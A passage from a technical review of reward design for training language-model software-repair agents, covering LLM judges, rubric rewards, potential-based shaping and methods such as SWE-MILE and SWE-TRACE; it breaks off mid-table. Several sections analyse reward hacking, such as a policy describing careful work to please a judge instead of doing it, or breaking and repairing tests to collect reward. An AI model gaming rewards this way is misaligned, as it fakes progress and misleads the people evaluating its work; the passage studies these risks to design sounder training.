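Cui and colleagues tried the same method on their stronger 9-billion-parameter model. It solved 57.9 percent of SWE-bench Verified with gated step rewards and 58.2 percent with plain GRPO. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, it solved 34.1 and 33.9 percent, respectively. A model at this level already makes mostly valid tool calls, so rewards for valid calls presumably do little to separate its good attempts from its bad ones. Verma's activity rewards in runs SW4 to SW6 had a similar weakness, because they were given for longer outputs and more commands whether or not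 these led to a fix.

### Judges that choose actions or training data

A fixed rule can check whether a command ran, but not whether running it was sensible. A language model can at least try to judge that. Researchers often call such a judge a *process reward model*, although some use the name for judges that score only finished attempts.

The risk depends on how the trainer uses the judge. A judge can pick the agent's next action or final patch while the agent is working, or pick the attempts that a model later imitates. In reinforcement learning, the judge sets the reward and the policy adjusts to it at every update, so only this use gives the policy hundreds of chances to find and exploit the judge's mistakes.

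*SWE-Shepherd* (Dihan and Khan, 2026) used a judge only to pick actions. The judge's training data came from attempts at the 1,794 SWE-bench tasks outside the Verified subset. Hand-written rules scored each action for running successfully, opening relevant files, changing the right file, improving test results and avoiding repetition. Each action's label also included a discounted share of later rewards. The judge, a language model with an added output for a single number, was trained on more than 15,000 examples to predict these labels. At each turn, it scored several candidate actions from GPT-5-mini, and the agent took the highest-scoring one.

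On 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks, the agent solved 51 with the judge and 57 without it. The judge shortened the average attempt from 15.2 to 12.2 steps, but the cost per task rose from 2.9 to 5.3 cents. The six-task gap could be chance, but the average step reward is more telling. It was 0.4894 on solved tasks and 0.4818 on unsolved ones, so the rules behind the labels barely distinguished success from failure. A judge that learns to reproduce such rules can't do much better.

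In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a judge to build better training data. The judge, a general reasoning model from ByteDance, follows a *rubric*, a written list of weighted criteria. This rubric gives equal weight to following a sensible workflow, gaining useful information, planning from earlier findings, and avoiding errors and loops. The judge also sees the developers' patch.

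While a 36-billion-parameter model worked on a training task, the trainer sampled several next actions and the judge picked one. In another version, the judge compared segments of five or seven turns. Segments are easier to tell apart, and they include the output of each command, which the judge can't see for single actions unless the trainer runs every candidate in its own sandbox. But bad habits can continue until the end of a segment. In both versions, the trainer kept only attempts whose final patch passed the tests, then fine-tuned the model on 500 such attempts.

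| How the trainer collected the attempts | SWE-bench Verified (%) |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning on attempts | 28.0 |
| Kept those that passed the tests | 36.6 |
| Also picked each action from 3 candidates | 39.3 |
| Also picked each action from 5 candidates | 42.6 |
| Also picked each 7-turn segment from 3 candidates | 40.2 |
| Also picked each 5-turn segment from 3 candidates | 40.5 |

The models trained on the judge's choices also made fewer avoidable mistakes. With five candidates per turn, 27.8 percent of attempts contained an error such as opening a missing file, compared with 32.7 percent for the model trained on test results alone.

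This is a fairly safe way to use a judge. The data is fixed before the model learns from it, so the model can't search for the judge's weaknesses, and an attempt that pleases the judge but fails the tests never enters the data. But showing the judge the developers' patch has a drawback. The judge may pick an action because it leads to the right file, even if nothing the agent has seen so far points there, and the model then learns to copy an unjustified guess.

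### Judges that set the reward

Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, at the phone maker vivo, put a rubric judge inside reinforcement learning. Despite the name process reward model, it scores each attempt once, after the attempt has ended. A model called MiniMax 2.5 writes a separate rubric for each training task, listing the files that should matter, the kind of edit expected, and a reasonable number of steps. The team fine-tunes a rubric writer on these examples and then trains the judge on pairs of attempts. In some pairs, one attempt passed the tests and the other failed. In others, both were plausible and MiniMax 2.5 preferred one under the rubric. For a preferred attempt with score s⁺ and a rejected one with score s⁻, the loss is

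−log σ( s⁺ − s⁻ )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred attempt's score rises above the other's.

The judge's score s lies between 0 and 1, and the reward combines it with the test result:

- R = (1 − γ) · s if the tests fail
- R = γ + (1 − γ) · s if the tests pass

γ is a constant between ½ and 1. With γ = 0.7, failures receive rewards between 0 and 0.3 and passes between 0.7 and 1, so a failure always receives less than a pass, whatever score the judge gives it.

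The team trained two models from the same fine-tuned starting points, once with this reward and once with test results alone.

| Model | Before RL (%) | Tests only (%) | Tests and judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.8 | 36.2 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 59.2 | 61.1 | 63.5 |

The judge added 2.7 and 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the trained models used about 10 percent fewer tokens per task. Training on tests alone made the smaller model worse, so most of the judge's benefit for that model came from preventing this decline. In the comparison by Cui and colleagues, the method also beat plain GRPO, 60.5 percent to 58.2 percent.

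The gap between passes and failures limits the judge's influence only in groups that contain both. When every attempt fails, the judge's scores alone determine which ones are reinforced. GRPO can then amplify a slight preference for one failure until it counts as much as the only correct fix in a group would, as it could with Verma's activity rewards. On tasks the policy rarely solves, most groups contain no success, so the judge's small preferences would steer most of the training.

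Han and colleagues also used the judge to choose between candidate actions while the trained agent was working. This raised the 30-billion-parameter model from 63.5 to 71.2 percent, more than three times the gain from using the judge in training, but increased the time per task from 22.4 to 36.5 minutes. Running several complete attempts and choosing between them took 63.8 minutes and reached 69.9 percent.

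### Good at picking answers, bad at training

Testing a judge on picking finished patches takes much less compute than training with it, but a judge that picks well can still fail in training. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2026) reports two judges that improved results by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, when picking the best of several attempts. Reinforcement learning steadily improved the policy with one judge and collapsed with the other.

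The two judges differed in AUC (area under the curve) and calibration, which picking doesn't test. AUC is the probability that a judge scores a random passing attempt above a random failing one. It was 0.764 for the good judge and 0.669 for the bad one, where guessing gives 0.5. If a judge is well calibrated, about 90 percent of the attempts it scores near 0.9 should pass. The average gap between scores and pass rates was 0.077 for the good judge and 0.210 for the bad one.

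A judge can pick a correct attempt from a group and still give scores that mislead training. In an invented group of five, three attempts pass and score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, while two fail and score 0.8 and 0.6. The judge's top choice passed, but the mean score is 0.56, so a training update that compares each score with the mean would discourage two of the three correct fixes and encourage both failures.

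The bad judge was worse on both measures, so the experiment can't show which weakness caused the collapse. Subtracting the group mean removes any error that shifts every score in a group by the same amount, so misranking is a more likely cause than uniform overconfidence.

Shum and colleagues trained their final judge, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, to read a whole attempt and answer YES or NO to whether it solved the task. The training attempts came from Qwen3-Coder and Claude 4 models, and fail-to-pass tests supplied the labels. The score is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. The average calibration gap fell from 0.481 after training on 500 attempts to 0.067 after 100,000. The length of text the judge could read also mattered, since only 12.5 percent of the attempts fit within 32,000 tokens.

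An attempt that solves the task earns 1 + s, where s is the judge's score, an unfinished attempt earns −0.5 + s, and any other failure earns s. A failed attempt with s = 1 therefore earns as much as a successful one with s = 0, whereas the formula in *SWE-TRACE* always rewards success more than failure. Even so, training with this reward raised Qwen3-30B-A3B to 54.8 percent on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8 percent for training on tests alone. Training on the judge's score alone brought faster progress at first but levelled off lower than the combination. The table gives the percentage solved on other benchmarks.

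| Reward during training | SWE-bench Live (Lite) | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and judge | 22.4 | 35.7 | 32.5 |
| Tests only | 20.0 | 33.3 | 30.0 |
| Judge only | 20.4 | 33.0 | 31.3 |
| Poorly calibrated judge only | 12.0 | 21.0 | 15.0 |

Rewards from a good judge alone worked about as well as rewards from tests alone. A poor judge cut scores by a third to a half, and the usual check of how well a judge picks answers wouldn't have predicted the drop.

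### Scoring attempts before they end

Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Before the Rollout Ends*, stop every training attempt after 40 turns and score what the agent has done so far. They do not use test results to update the model. They trained and tested Qwen 3.5 9B on SWE-bench Verified, using three different splits of its tasks into 250 for training, 50 for validation and 200 for testing.

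The tests play their part earlier. For each training task, a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compares past attempts that succeeded and failed and writes a rubric that explains the difference. A search then adjusts the weights of the criteria until the scores agree with the test results as often as possible. On pairs of attempts held out from the search, this raised agreement from 66.4 to 72.9 percent. (The same attempts appear in other pairs that the search did use, so the figure is probably optimistic.) During reinforcement learning, a cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, applies the rubric to the unfinished attempts:

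s = Σₖ wₖ · rₖ / Σₖ wₖ

where rₖ is the score on criterion k and wₖ is its weight. The judge has to cite evidence from the attempt for each score. The advantage is s minus the group mean, without division by the standard deviation, which avoids blowing up tiny differences. If the judge can't tell the attempts apart, or their scores on the criteria are too close, the trainer discards the group and samples again.

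The two comparison runs used the same settings, with complete attempts and a reward based on the share of tests passed. One updated the policy on the whole attempt, and the other updated it on only the first 40 turns.

| Training method | Test tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5 |
| Complete attempts, test reward | 49.7 |
| Complete attempts, test reward, update on first 40 turns | 49.8 |
| Attempts stopped at 40 turns, rubric reward | 51.6 |

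The rubric run used 52.7 percent fewer tokens during training. Its 1.9-point lead is small, and the confidence intervals of about one point account for variation across repeated tests of the same models but not across repeated training runs. It is safer to conclude that the rubric run did about as well with about half the tokens.

That is surprising, because the rubric scores often didn't match the test results. Yao and colleagues checked 21,938 pairs of attempts with different test rewards, and the rubric ranked the two attempts in the same order as the tests in only 60.9 percent of pairs. During training, the figure ranged from 54 to 70 percent.

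### Why a judge that is often wrong can still train a policy

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. The quality of an unfinished attempt is its chance of ending in a fix, but a test result shows only whether it did so once. Suppose two unfinished attempts have a 55 and a 45 percent chance of success, and exactly one of them passes. The one that passes will be the better one only about 60 percent of the time (0.3025 / 0.505). If the chances are 60 and 40 percent, the figure is 69 percent. Even a perfect judge would therefore often disagree with the final results, and 60.9 percent may not be far below the best possible.

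Random errors also cancel out. A judge with 60.9 percent agreement gets about 609 of 1,000 pairs right, while guessing would get about 500. Yao and colleagues prove that the random part of the error in an update shrinks with the square root of the number of groups, so with their batches of 16 groups it is about a quarter of what it would be with one group. The proof requires that the errors don't lean consistently in one direction. If the judge always overrates attempts that run many commands, a larger batch won't help, and the policy will learn to run many commands.

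The rubric also provides a signal more often. The trainer had to discard or resample a group when every attempt in it got the same reward, which happened to 34.3 percent of groups in the test-reward run but only 9.9 percent in the rubric run. Some of the additional usable groups contained only attempts that went on to fail.

Most of the learning may happen in the first 40 turns. The policy's average entropy was 0.399 over turns 1 to 40 and 0.312 over turns 41 to 80, so it had more open choices early on. This fits with the two test-reward runs scoring the same, even though one dropped the later turns from the update.

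These results don't show that the rubric could replace the tests, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the rubric from earlier test results on the same tasks. The training set also had only 250 tasks, and the test-reward run stopped improving after 128 to 256 steps. The recipe that run follows normally uses 14,600 tasks, and with that many, the tests might provide enough varied groups on their own.

### Cost, exploitation and dependence on a stronger model

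Cui and colleagues object that judges add computation and delay, and that their scores don't rest on verified changes in the repository. How much computation and delay a judge adds overall depends on what it replaces. In one of their own training runs, the final tests took 8.9 seconds per attempt and the model's text generation took 327, so a judge that only replaces the tests saves almost no time. Stopping attempts early does save computation because it removes turns, but the 52.7 percent saving doesn't count the work of collecting past attempts and writing the rubrics. Yao and colleagues reply that a trainer does this work once and reuses the rubrics, and that training a separate reward model on the same attempts would usually take at least as much work.

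Exploitation is harder to rule out. A judge reads text that the policy wrote, so the policy may learn to describe careful work instead of doing it. *SWE-TRACE* and *SWE-RM* keep the test result in the reward, which limits the damage on tasks the policy sometimes solves. The early-stopping method has no such check during training and relies on the judge citing evidence. Severe exploitation would show up in resolve rates, but a harmless-looking habit that the policy slowly learns from the judge might not.

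The timing of the judge's rewards may matter too. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, had small models judge their own progress in text games and web shopping. Before each action, the model labels the attempt so far as positive, neutral or negative, worth +0.1, 0 or −0.1. On the shopping tasks, 15 positive labels add up to 1.5, more than the reward of 1 for completing a task. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reached a success rate of 39.7 percent with these rewards at full strength from the start, and 49.2 percent when the labels were used only as guidance, without rewards. It did best, at 56.3 percent, when the rewards were phased in after 40 steps and removed before the end, so that the last updates followed the real outcome. The researchers didn't test this on software repair.

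Most of the successful judges rely on a model stronger than the policy. In early experiments, Yao and colleagues found that rubrics from a relatively weak model couldn't match training on test results. When two agents differed in strength, the stronger agent's notes on past attempts helped a judge choose between the weaker one's attempts, but the weaker agent's notes lowered the stronger one's results by 5 to 7 points. Model-written test suites also did worse than the project's own tests in Wang and Ammanabrolu's runs, leading to scores of 7.2 and 9.3 percent compared with 22.0 percent.

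Huang and colleagues argue that a judge needs only to recognise good work, which is easier than producing it. They tested this by repeating their experiment with a policy that solved 48.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified and a judge that solved only 43 percent. Fine-tuning on attempts that passed the tests lowered the policy's score to 46.8 percent, and adding the judge's choices raised it to 50.6 percent. But this judge compared the agent's actions with the developers' patch, which is available for training tasks taken from real pull requests but not for work that nobody has done yet.

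## Step rewards from measured progress in the repository

A trainer can measure progress directly by running the tests that a fix must pass partway through an attempt and counting how many pass. This avoids relying on fixed rules, which can reward busy work, or on a judge, whose opinion can be wrong. The difficulty is turning those counts into rewards that the agent can't collect repeatedly. If every repaired test earned a bonus, an agent could keep breaking and repairing the same function to earn more.

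### Rewarding the change in a score

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* which extra rewards are safe to add. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides of the same title about that paper, describes an example of what can go wrong. The trainers of a simulated bicycle rewarded it for riding towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

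The solution is to give every state s a score Φ(s), called its *potential*, and to reward the change in that score:

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on future rewards. With γ = 1, the extra rewards in an attempt of T turns add up to

(Φ₁ − Φ₀) + (Φ₂ − Φ₁) + … + (Φ_T − Φ_{T−1}) = Φ_T − Φ₀

Each potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. The total depends only on the first and last potentials, and a loop that returns to its starting state adds nothing to it.

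In Klassen's simplified version of the bicycle problem, each move has a reward of −1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. With a bonus of 3 for every move towards the goal, one move forward and one back earn (3 − 1) − 1 = +1, so the agent can earn more by riding back and forth forever than by reaching the goal. If the bonus is instead the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each position closer to the goal, the move back loses an extra 3, and the round trip totals −2, the same as with no bonus.

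Rewarding the level of a score causes a similar problem in programming. *COBALT* (2026) trains models to write short programs over several turns. In early experiments, each program earned a reward equal to the share of tests it passed, and the models learned to keep submitting partly correct programs. The final version uses a staged reward for correctness plus a tenth of the improvement over the best earlier program.

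### What the 1999 theorem guarantees

Ng and colleagues prove that adding rewards of the form F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. If Q(s, a) is the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, the added rewards change it to Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, so the best action stays the best. This holds even if the potential is inaccurate, and according to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), the potential may change during training.

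They also prove that any other change, apart from rescaling all rewards by a positive factor or adding a constant, can make a worse policy optimal in some task. For example, *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) points out that an agent can't collect a one-time milestone bonus repeatedly, but the bonus can still change which attempts score best. A bonus on every step favours long attempts.

The theorem has conditions. Either γ is below 1, or every policy must eventually reach a final state that pays nothing more. For attempts of limited length, Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up the discounted rewards over N steps and gets

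shaped total = original total + γ^N·Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the agent does, but the final potential Φ(s_N) depends on where the attempt ends. In his example, one ending has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and another has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Moving from a state with potential 0 to the first ending gives a shaped reward of 1,000γ, and moving to the second gives 100 + 10γ, so the worse ending gets the higher shaped reward whenever γ is above 10/99.

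Setting the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops fixes this, because the last step then subtracts everything the agent gained from the potential earlier. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the same result for a policy that controls the harness of a language-model agent. Its experiments use a potential of zero throughout, so they don't test whether rewards based on a potential help.

### How SWE-MILE measures progress

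Cui and colleagues apply the idea to repair tasks in *SWE-MILE*, with a potential made of two scores.

The *navigation score* measures whether the agent has found the relevant files. Each relevant file counts 0 until the agent sees it, 0.2 once its path appears in search results, and 1 once the agent has read some of its contents. The trainer keeps the highest value reached, so rereading a file adds nothing. Failed commands also add nothing. The score is the average over all relevant files, which are identified from the dataset's annotations or the developers' patch.

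The *verification score* comes from the tests:

Φ_ver = p − 0.1·[b > 0] − 0.5·b

Here p is the share of fail-to-pass tests that now pass, and b is the share of pass-to-pass tests that now fail. The bracket is 1 if any pass-to-pass test now fails and 0 otherwise. Without this fixed deduction, one broken test among hundreds would barely lower the score. The score starts at 0, reaches 1 when all these tests pass, and falls below 0 if the agent breaks tests without fixing any.

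The potential is 0.05 times the navigation score plus 0.2 times the verification score, so it can't exceed 0.25. The reward for a turn, rₜ, is the change in the potential. Because a correct edit usually depends on the searches before it, the method also passes part of each reward back to earlier turns:

Cₜ = rₜ + 0.2 · ( 0.9·rₜ₊₁ + 0.9²·rₜ₊₂ + … )

A malformed tool call subtracts a further 0.25, as much as an entire fix can add. The trainer adds the credit Cₜ to the attempt's RLOO advantage, which always lies between −1 and 1. It doesn't normalise the credit across attempts, because turn 12 of one attempt may have little in common with turn 12 of another.

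Suppose a task has one relevant file, two target tests and 50 other tests. For the last column, suppose also that the attempt passes, along with 7 of the other 15 attempts in its group, which gives it an RLOO advantage of 1 − 7/15, or 0.53.

| Turn | Change in potential | Credit | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search lists the relevant file's path | +0.010 | +0.044 | +0.58 |
| 2. Reads an unrelated file | 0 | +0.038 | +0.57 |
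| 3. Reads the relevant file | +0.040 | +0.074 | +0.61 |
| 4. Edit fixes one target test but breaks 1 of the 50 others | +0.078 | +0.100 | +0.63 |
| 5. Edit completes the fix | +0.122 | +0.122 | +0.66 |
| 6. Submits | 0 | 0 | +0.53 |

In turn 4, p is 0.5 and b is 0.02, so the verification score is 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.01 = 0.39, and a fifth of that is 0.078. The changes add up to 0.25.

The unrelated file still gets a high advantage, partly because backward credit doesn't distinguish a detour from a useful search. In an evenly split group, progress credit only adjusts the advantage from the final result. Progress credit matters more when the final result gives little information about an attempt. If 1 attempt in 16 passes, each failure has an RLOO advantage of only −1/15, about −0.07. An edit in a failed attempt that fixes one of two target tests and breaks nothing gets 0.10 in progress credit,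 so its total advantage is positive and training encourages it.

For repair tasks, SWE-MILE discards a group of attempts if they all pass or all fail, then samples the hard tasks again, so progress credit doesn't help with tasks the policy never solves.

### Running the tests beside the agent

Stopping the agent to run the tests after every edit would slow training, so Cui and colleagues give each attempt a second sandbox that starts out identical to the first. After every action, their software checks whether the repository's fingerprint has changed. If it has, the second sandbox repeats the action and runs the tests while the model writes its next turn.

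Repeating an edit took 1.8 seconds on average, and testing it took 7.3. With about four such edits per attempt, this added about 36 seconds of work, roughly a tenth of the time the agent needed to write and execute its turns. Nearly all of this work overlapped with the agent's own, so it delayed the end of an attempt by only 2.1 seconds on average. The tests run on the training machines' CPUs, which are mostly idle while the GPUs generate text.

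The method relies on the second sandbox reaching the same state as the first. This usually works for a repository in a closed sandbox, but repeating an action is harder for a web agent, for example, when the site keeps changing.

### Results on repair tasks

Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B with each method on the same 1,952 tasks and tested each resulting model four times on every benchmark task. The table gives the average success rate and number of turns. Gated rewards come from fixed rules, SWE-TRACE adds a judge's score to the test results, and GiGPO and GraphGPO compare attempts that pass through the same state.

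| Training method | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Turns | SWE-bench Pro (%) | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6 | 79.6 | 30.8 | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 58.2 | 113.5 | 33.9 | 111.6 |
| Gated rewards | 57.9 | 107.4 | 34.1 | 114.1 |
| GiGPO | 58.4 | 93.5 | 34.7 | 91.2 |
| GraphGPO | 59.9 | 91.4 | 35.1 | 89.7 |
| SWE-TRACE | 60.5 | 117.3 | 36.6 | 120.6 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8 | 81.8 | 39.3 | 78.4 |

SWE-MILE gained 10.2 points on Verified, more than twice GRPO's gain, and 8.5 points on Pro, where GRPO gained 3.1. It used about as many turns as the untrained model, while GRPO used about 30 percent more on Pro and 43 percent more on Verified.

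Some of the shorter attempts may result from a rule that lowers the reward when an attempt passes but reaches the turn or context limit. The reward is then the fraction of the attempt's turns taken to complete the fix. An agent that finishes the fix at turn 120 but continues until it hits a limit at turn 200 gets 0.6 instead of 1.

### Which parts matter

Cui and colleagues also trained versions with parts removed or replaced.

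| Version | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Turns | SWE-bench Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.8 | 81.8 | 39.3 |
| GRPO advantage in place of RLOO | 62.7 | 89.2 | 38.2 |
| Shell as the only working tool | 62.2 | 85.2 | 38.6 |
| No navigation score | 62.0 | 87.3 | 38.0 |
| No backward credit | 61.4 | 94.4 | 38.3 |
| No verification score | 60.7 | 96.4 | 35.8 |
| No progress credit at all | 59.4 | 115.5 | 34.7 |

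Progress credit as a whole adds 4.4 points on Verified and 4.6 on Pro. The test results matter most, especially on Pro, where removing them lowered performance by 3.5 points and removing the navigation score lowered it by 1.3. Differences of about a point between neighbouring rows could be due to chance.

The test results also seem to have made training more stable. The policy's entropy and its distance from the starting model rose noticeably late in training in the two runs without them, but stayed fairly steady in the two runs that kept the verification score.

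As Cui and colleagues increased the weights on progress credit, scores on both benchmarks first rose and then fell. They suggest that strong signals suppress exploration. Overweighting verification did more harm than overweighting navigation.

Huo and colleagues saw the same pattern in ALFWorld, the text game of household chores. Their method multiplies each turn's return by a factor based on the game's replies, so a turn that gets the reply "Nothing happens" counts for less. One part of the factor penalises several unproductive turns in a row. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the score was 91.0 percent without that part, 95.3 percent at a weight of 0.8, and 89.9 percent at 1.6. (A failed attempt with a return of zero still has a return of zero after the multiplication, so this method mainly separates the turns of successful attempts.)

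### How fair the comparison is

Cui and colleagues reimplemented every competing method, sometimes with changes. For SWE-TRACE, they used Qwen3.8-27B to write and apply the rubrics instead of training a judge. For GiGPO and GraphGPO, they defined a state by the number of target tests passing, the number of other tests passing, and the relevant files the agent had found or read. These two methods had the same test results and file lists as SWE-MILE, so SWE-MILE's lead over them must come from how it uses that information.

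The SWE-TRACE baseline looks fair, because its 2.3-point lead over GRPO is close to the gains its developers, Han and colleagues, reported over training on tests alone. In a separate comparison with Qwen3-14B, Li and colleagues found that SWE-TRACE reached 39.1 percent, 2.7 points above GRPO.

The choice of checkpoint is a weaker point. Cui and colleagues tested the model every five training steps and report each method's best result, which favors lucky measurements. If a model's true score stayed level and each measurement had a standard error of one point, the best of ten would be about 1.5 points too high on average. This inflates the scores of all the trained models, so much of the bias cancels when comparing methods. The researchers also measured the effect of the weights on the two benchmarks in the table, so the settings may suit these benchmarks particularly well. Neither problem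 seems large enough to explain the 5.6-point lead over GRPO, but either could narrow the 3.3-point lead over SWE-TRACE.

### A separate test with repository snapshots

*CodeLift* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a related idea by training Qwen3-30B-A3B on 4,455 repair tasks, with the final checkpoint set in advance. Whenever the agent runs its own tests, the trainer saves a snapshot of the agent's changes and later runs the hidden tests on that snapshot. The turns leading up to the snapshot get its score minus the average final score of the other attempts. The score counts tests that pass and fail on exactly the same patches as one test, and gives harder tests more weight.

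In one attempt at a NumPy task, the agent's first edit passed all eight tests, but a later rewrite broke five of them. Every turn got −0.52 under a single final score, whereas with snapshots of the repository, the turns up to the first edit got +0.14 and only the rewrite got −0.52.

Snapshots can also penalise useful work. In an attempt on the web library aiohttp, the agent added the right check but forgot to import a name it used. The next snapshot therefore scored zero, and the turns before it received a reward of −0.86, although the check was part of the final, correct fix. SWE-MILE would give a smaller penalty. If the missing import broke two of the 65 existing tests, the potential would fall by only about 0.02.

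Snapshot credit raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 35.8 to 38.3 percent, but raised the score on the Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro only from 19.9 to 20.2 percent. With a different scoring rule, the gain was larger on Pro (2.4 points) than on Verified (1.1 points). The 95 percent interval for the 2.5-point gain on Verified runs from 1.0 to 4.0 points. It covers variation between tasks but not between training runs, and Xu and colleagues trained each version once.

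The gain is also hard to explain, because snapshots rarely changed the credit. Xu and colleagues counted 1,047 intermediate segments that received their own credit in a run of roughly 100,000 attempts. If that count is complete, snapshots affected about one attempt in a hundred, so luck in training may account for much of the gain. The trainer also had to test 2.35 extra patches per attempt.

### Why the 1999 guarantee doesn't carry over

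Cui and colleagues say their rewards naturally prevent reward hacking, and this is true of the simplest trick, which is to break a test and then collect reward for repairing it. Breaking one of 50 tests lowers the potential by 0.022, and repairing it earns the 0.022 back. If the repair comes on the next turn, the backward credit returns only 0.004 to the turn that broke the test, so that turn's credit stays negative.

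But SWE-MILE doesn't meet the conditions of the theorem. It doesn't reset the potential to zero at the end, so a solved task can finish at 0.25 and a near miss only slightly lower. Suppose the backward credit passed on all later changes in full. The credit for turn t would be

Cₜ = Φ_T − Φₜ₋₁

The second term is fixed before the model writes turn t, so it acts like a baseline and leaves the average update unchanged. The first term still affects the update, so the policy would in effect train on R + Φ_T, the test result plus a bonus for partial progress.

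That bonus can rank a policy that solves nothing above one that solves some of its tasks. A policy that solves a tenth of its tasks and makes no progress on the rest earns 0.1 × 1.25 = 0.125 on average. A policy that always finds the file, fixes the target tests and breaks one of 50 other tests never solves a task but earns 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.89 = 0.228.

Resetting the final potential to zero would remove the problem, but it would also remove the direct incentive for partial progress. The average update would then be the same as with the test result alone, and the potential would only reduce noise, as a critic's baseline does.

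The actual method credits a step with only a fifth of each later change in potential, and that share shrinks by a tenth with every turn of delay, so it undervalues steps that pay off later. Suppose a fix requires changing a function's arguments, which breaks 5 of 50 tests until the agent updates the code that calls it. The first edit lowers the potential by 0.03, and the second raises it by 0.23 and completes the fix. If the second edit comes on the next turn, the first edit's credit is +0.011. If it comes ten turns later, the credit is −0.014, so the agent is slightly penalized for a necessary step. At the chosen weights, this hardly matters beside an outcome advantage of 0.5, but larger weights would make it worse, which may be one reason larger weights lowered the scores. The benchmark results come from complete test runs, so the method's benefits evidently outweighed any such distortion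 on these tasks.

The navigation score needs a list of the files that the developers changed. A correct fix in a different file gets no navigation credit, and the list doesn't exist for problems that nobody has solved. The version without this score still reached 62.0 percent on SWE-bench Verified, more than any competing method, so a trainer could do without it. The verification score needs only the tests, but it counts every target test equally, even if one of them checks most of what the issue asks for.

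### Writing whole repositories

Cui and colleagues also trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B to write complete software packages from a specification, using 3,675 training tasks. They tested it on the 50 tasks of Doc2Repo and the 104 tasks of NL2Repo-Bench.

| Training method | Doc2Repo | NL2Repo-Bench | Turns on NL2Repo-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4 | 25.7 | 107.3 |
| GRPO | 51.3 | 28.0 | 124.3 |
| SWE-TRACE | 51.9 | 30.9 | 114.6 |
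| GraphGPO | 52.4 | 30.1 | 112.7 |
| SWE-MILE | 54.7 | 33.1 | 90.2 |

SWE-MILE again beat the next best method, by 2.3 and 2.2 points. These leads are less certain than those on repair tasks because there were so few test tasks.

These tasks have hundreds or thousands of tests, so the potential is the number of tests passed, not the share. The trainer caps the change in each step at a gain of three tests or a loss of six, then multiplies it by 0.1. The caps prevent huge rewards, but the rewards no longer sum to zero when the agent returns to an earlier state. An agent that breaks 40 tests in one edit loses 0.6. If it then repairs them in many small edits, each recovering at most three tests, it earns 4.0. The trainer makes this loophole harder to exploit by testing consecutive edits to the same files together. The trained model also took fewer turns than the others, so its turn count doesn't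 suggest that it found the loophole.

Testing takes far longer here than on repair tasks. One run of the tests took 309 seconds on average and each attempt needed about 27 runs, so an attempt in which the agent worked for 29 minutes required well over two hours of testing. Cui and colleagues used four test sandboxes per attempt, but only 35 percent of attempts had all their results when they ended. They let the remaining tests run while other attempts continued, and 96 percent had all their results by the end of the batch. Anyone training with fewer spare processors would have to test less often or run only some of the tests.

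## Learning from failed attempts

A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, and less when the result is predictable. For a policy that passes 5 percent of the time, the average is about 0.29 bits per attempt. The attempt may contain tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning and commands, a patch, and test output that identifies the broken function. GRPO raises or lowers the probability of all that text according to the score, and the policy learns nothing when every attempt in the group fails.

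Researchers have tried several ways of using failed attempts in training. Those closest to plain reinforcement learning let the agent retry and keep the binary reward, while those furthest from it replace that reward with a teacher model.

### Retrying with the test output in view

*FC-SWE* (Liufu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) keeps GRPO and the binary reward but retries each failed attempt once. The trainer samples eight attempts at each of 16 tasks. When a patch fails, the trainer restores the repository to its original state and starts a new attempt. The new prompt contains the issue, the failed patch and an excerpt of the test output, with error traces and failed assertions first. The agent may keep, revise or discard the old patch.

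Each attempt is rewarded for its own patch, so a failure followed by a success earns 0 and then 1. Giving both attempts a 1 because the second succeeded would train the policy to write the failed patch. In a test, the policy solved 51.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified within two attempts when trained with shared rewards, compared with 54.8 percent with separate rewards.

For the advantage, the trainer pools all attempts that actually ran on the task:

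Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the others) / (standard deviation of the others)

If the others all have the same reward, the trainer skips the division. A second attempt that never ran because the first one passed counts as missing, not as zero.

Suppose all eight first attempts fail and one of the eight retries passes. The first attempts alone would give GRPO no signal because their rewards are identical. With the retries included, the success gets +1, since the other 15 rewards are all zero, and each failure gets (0 − 1/15)/0.258, or about −0.26. However, the failures together weigh almost four times as much as the success.

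With pooling, the usual proof that a baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged no longer applies. A failed first attempt adds a retry to its own comparison group, so its baseline depends on its own result. Pooling also compares first attempts with retries that had the test output to help them.

The table gives percentages on SWE-bench Verified for Qwen3.5-4B, averaged over three rounds of testing. In the third row, the policy received only the issue when it retried during training. At test time, every policy received its failed patch and the test output for its second attempt.

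| Training | Solved at first attempt | Solved within two | First failures repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 36.3 | 11.6 |
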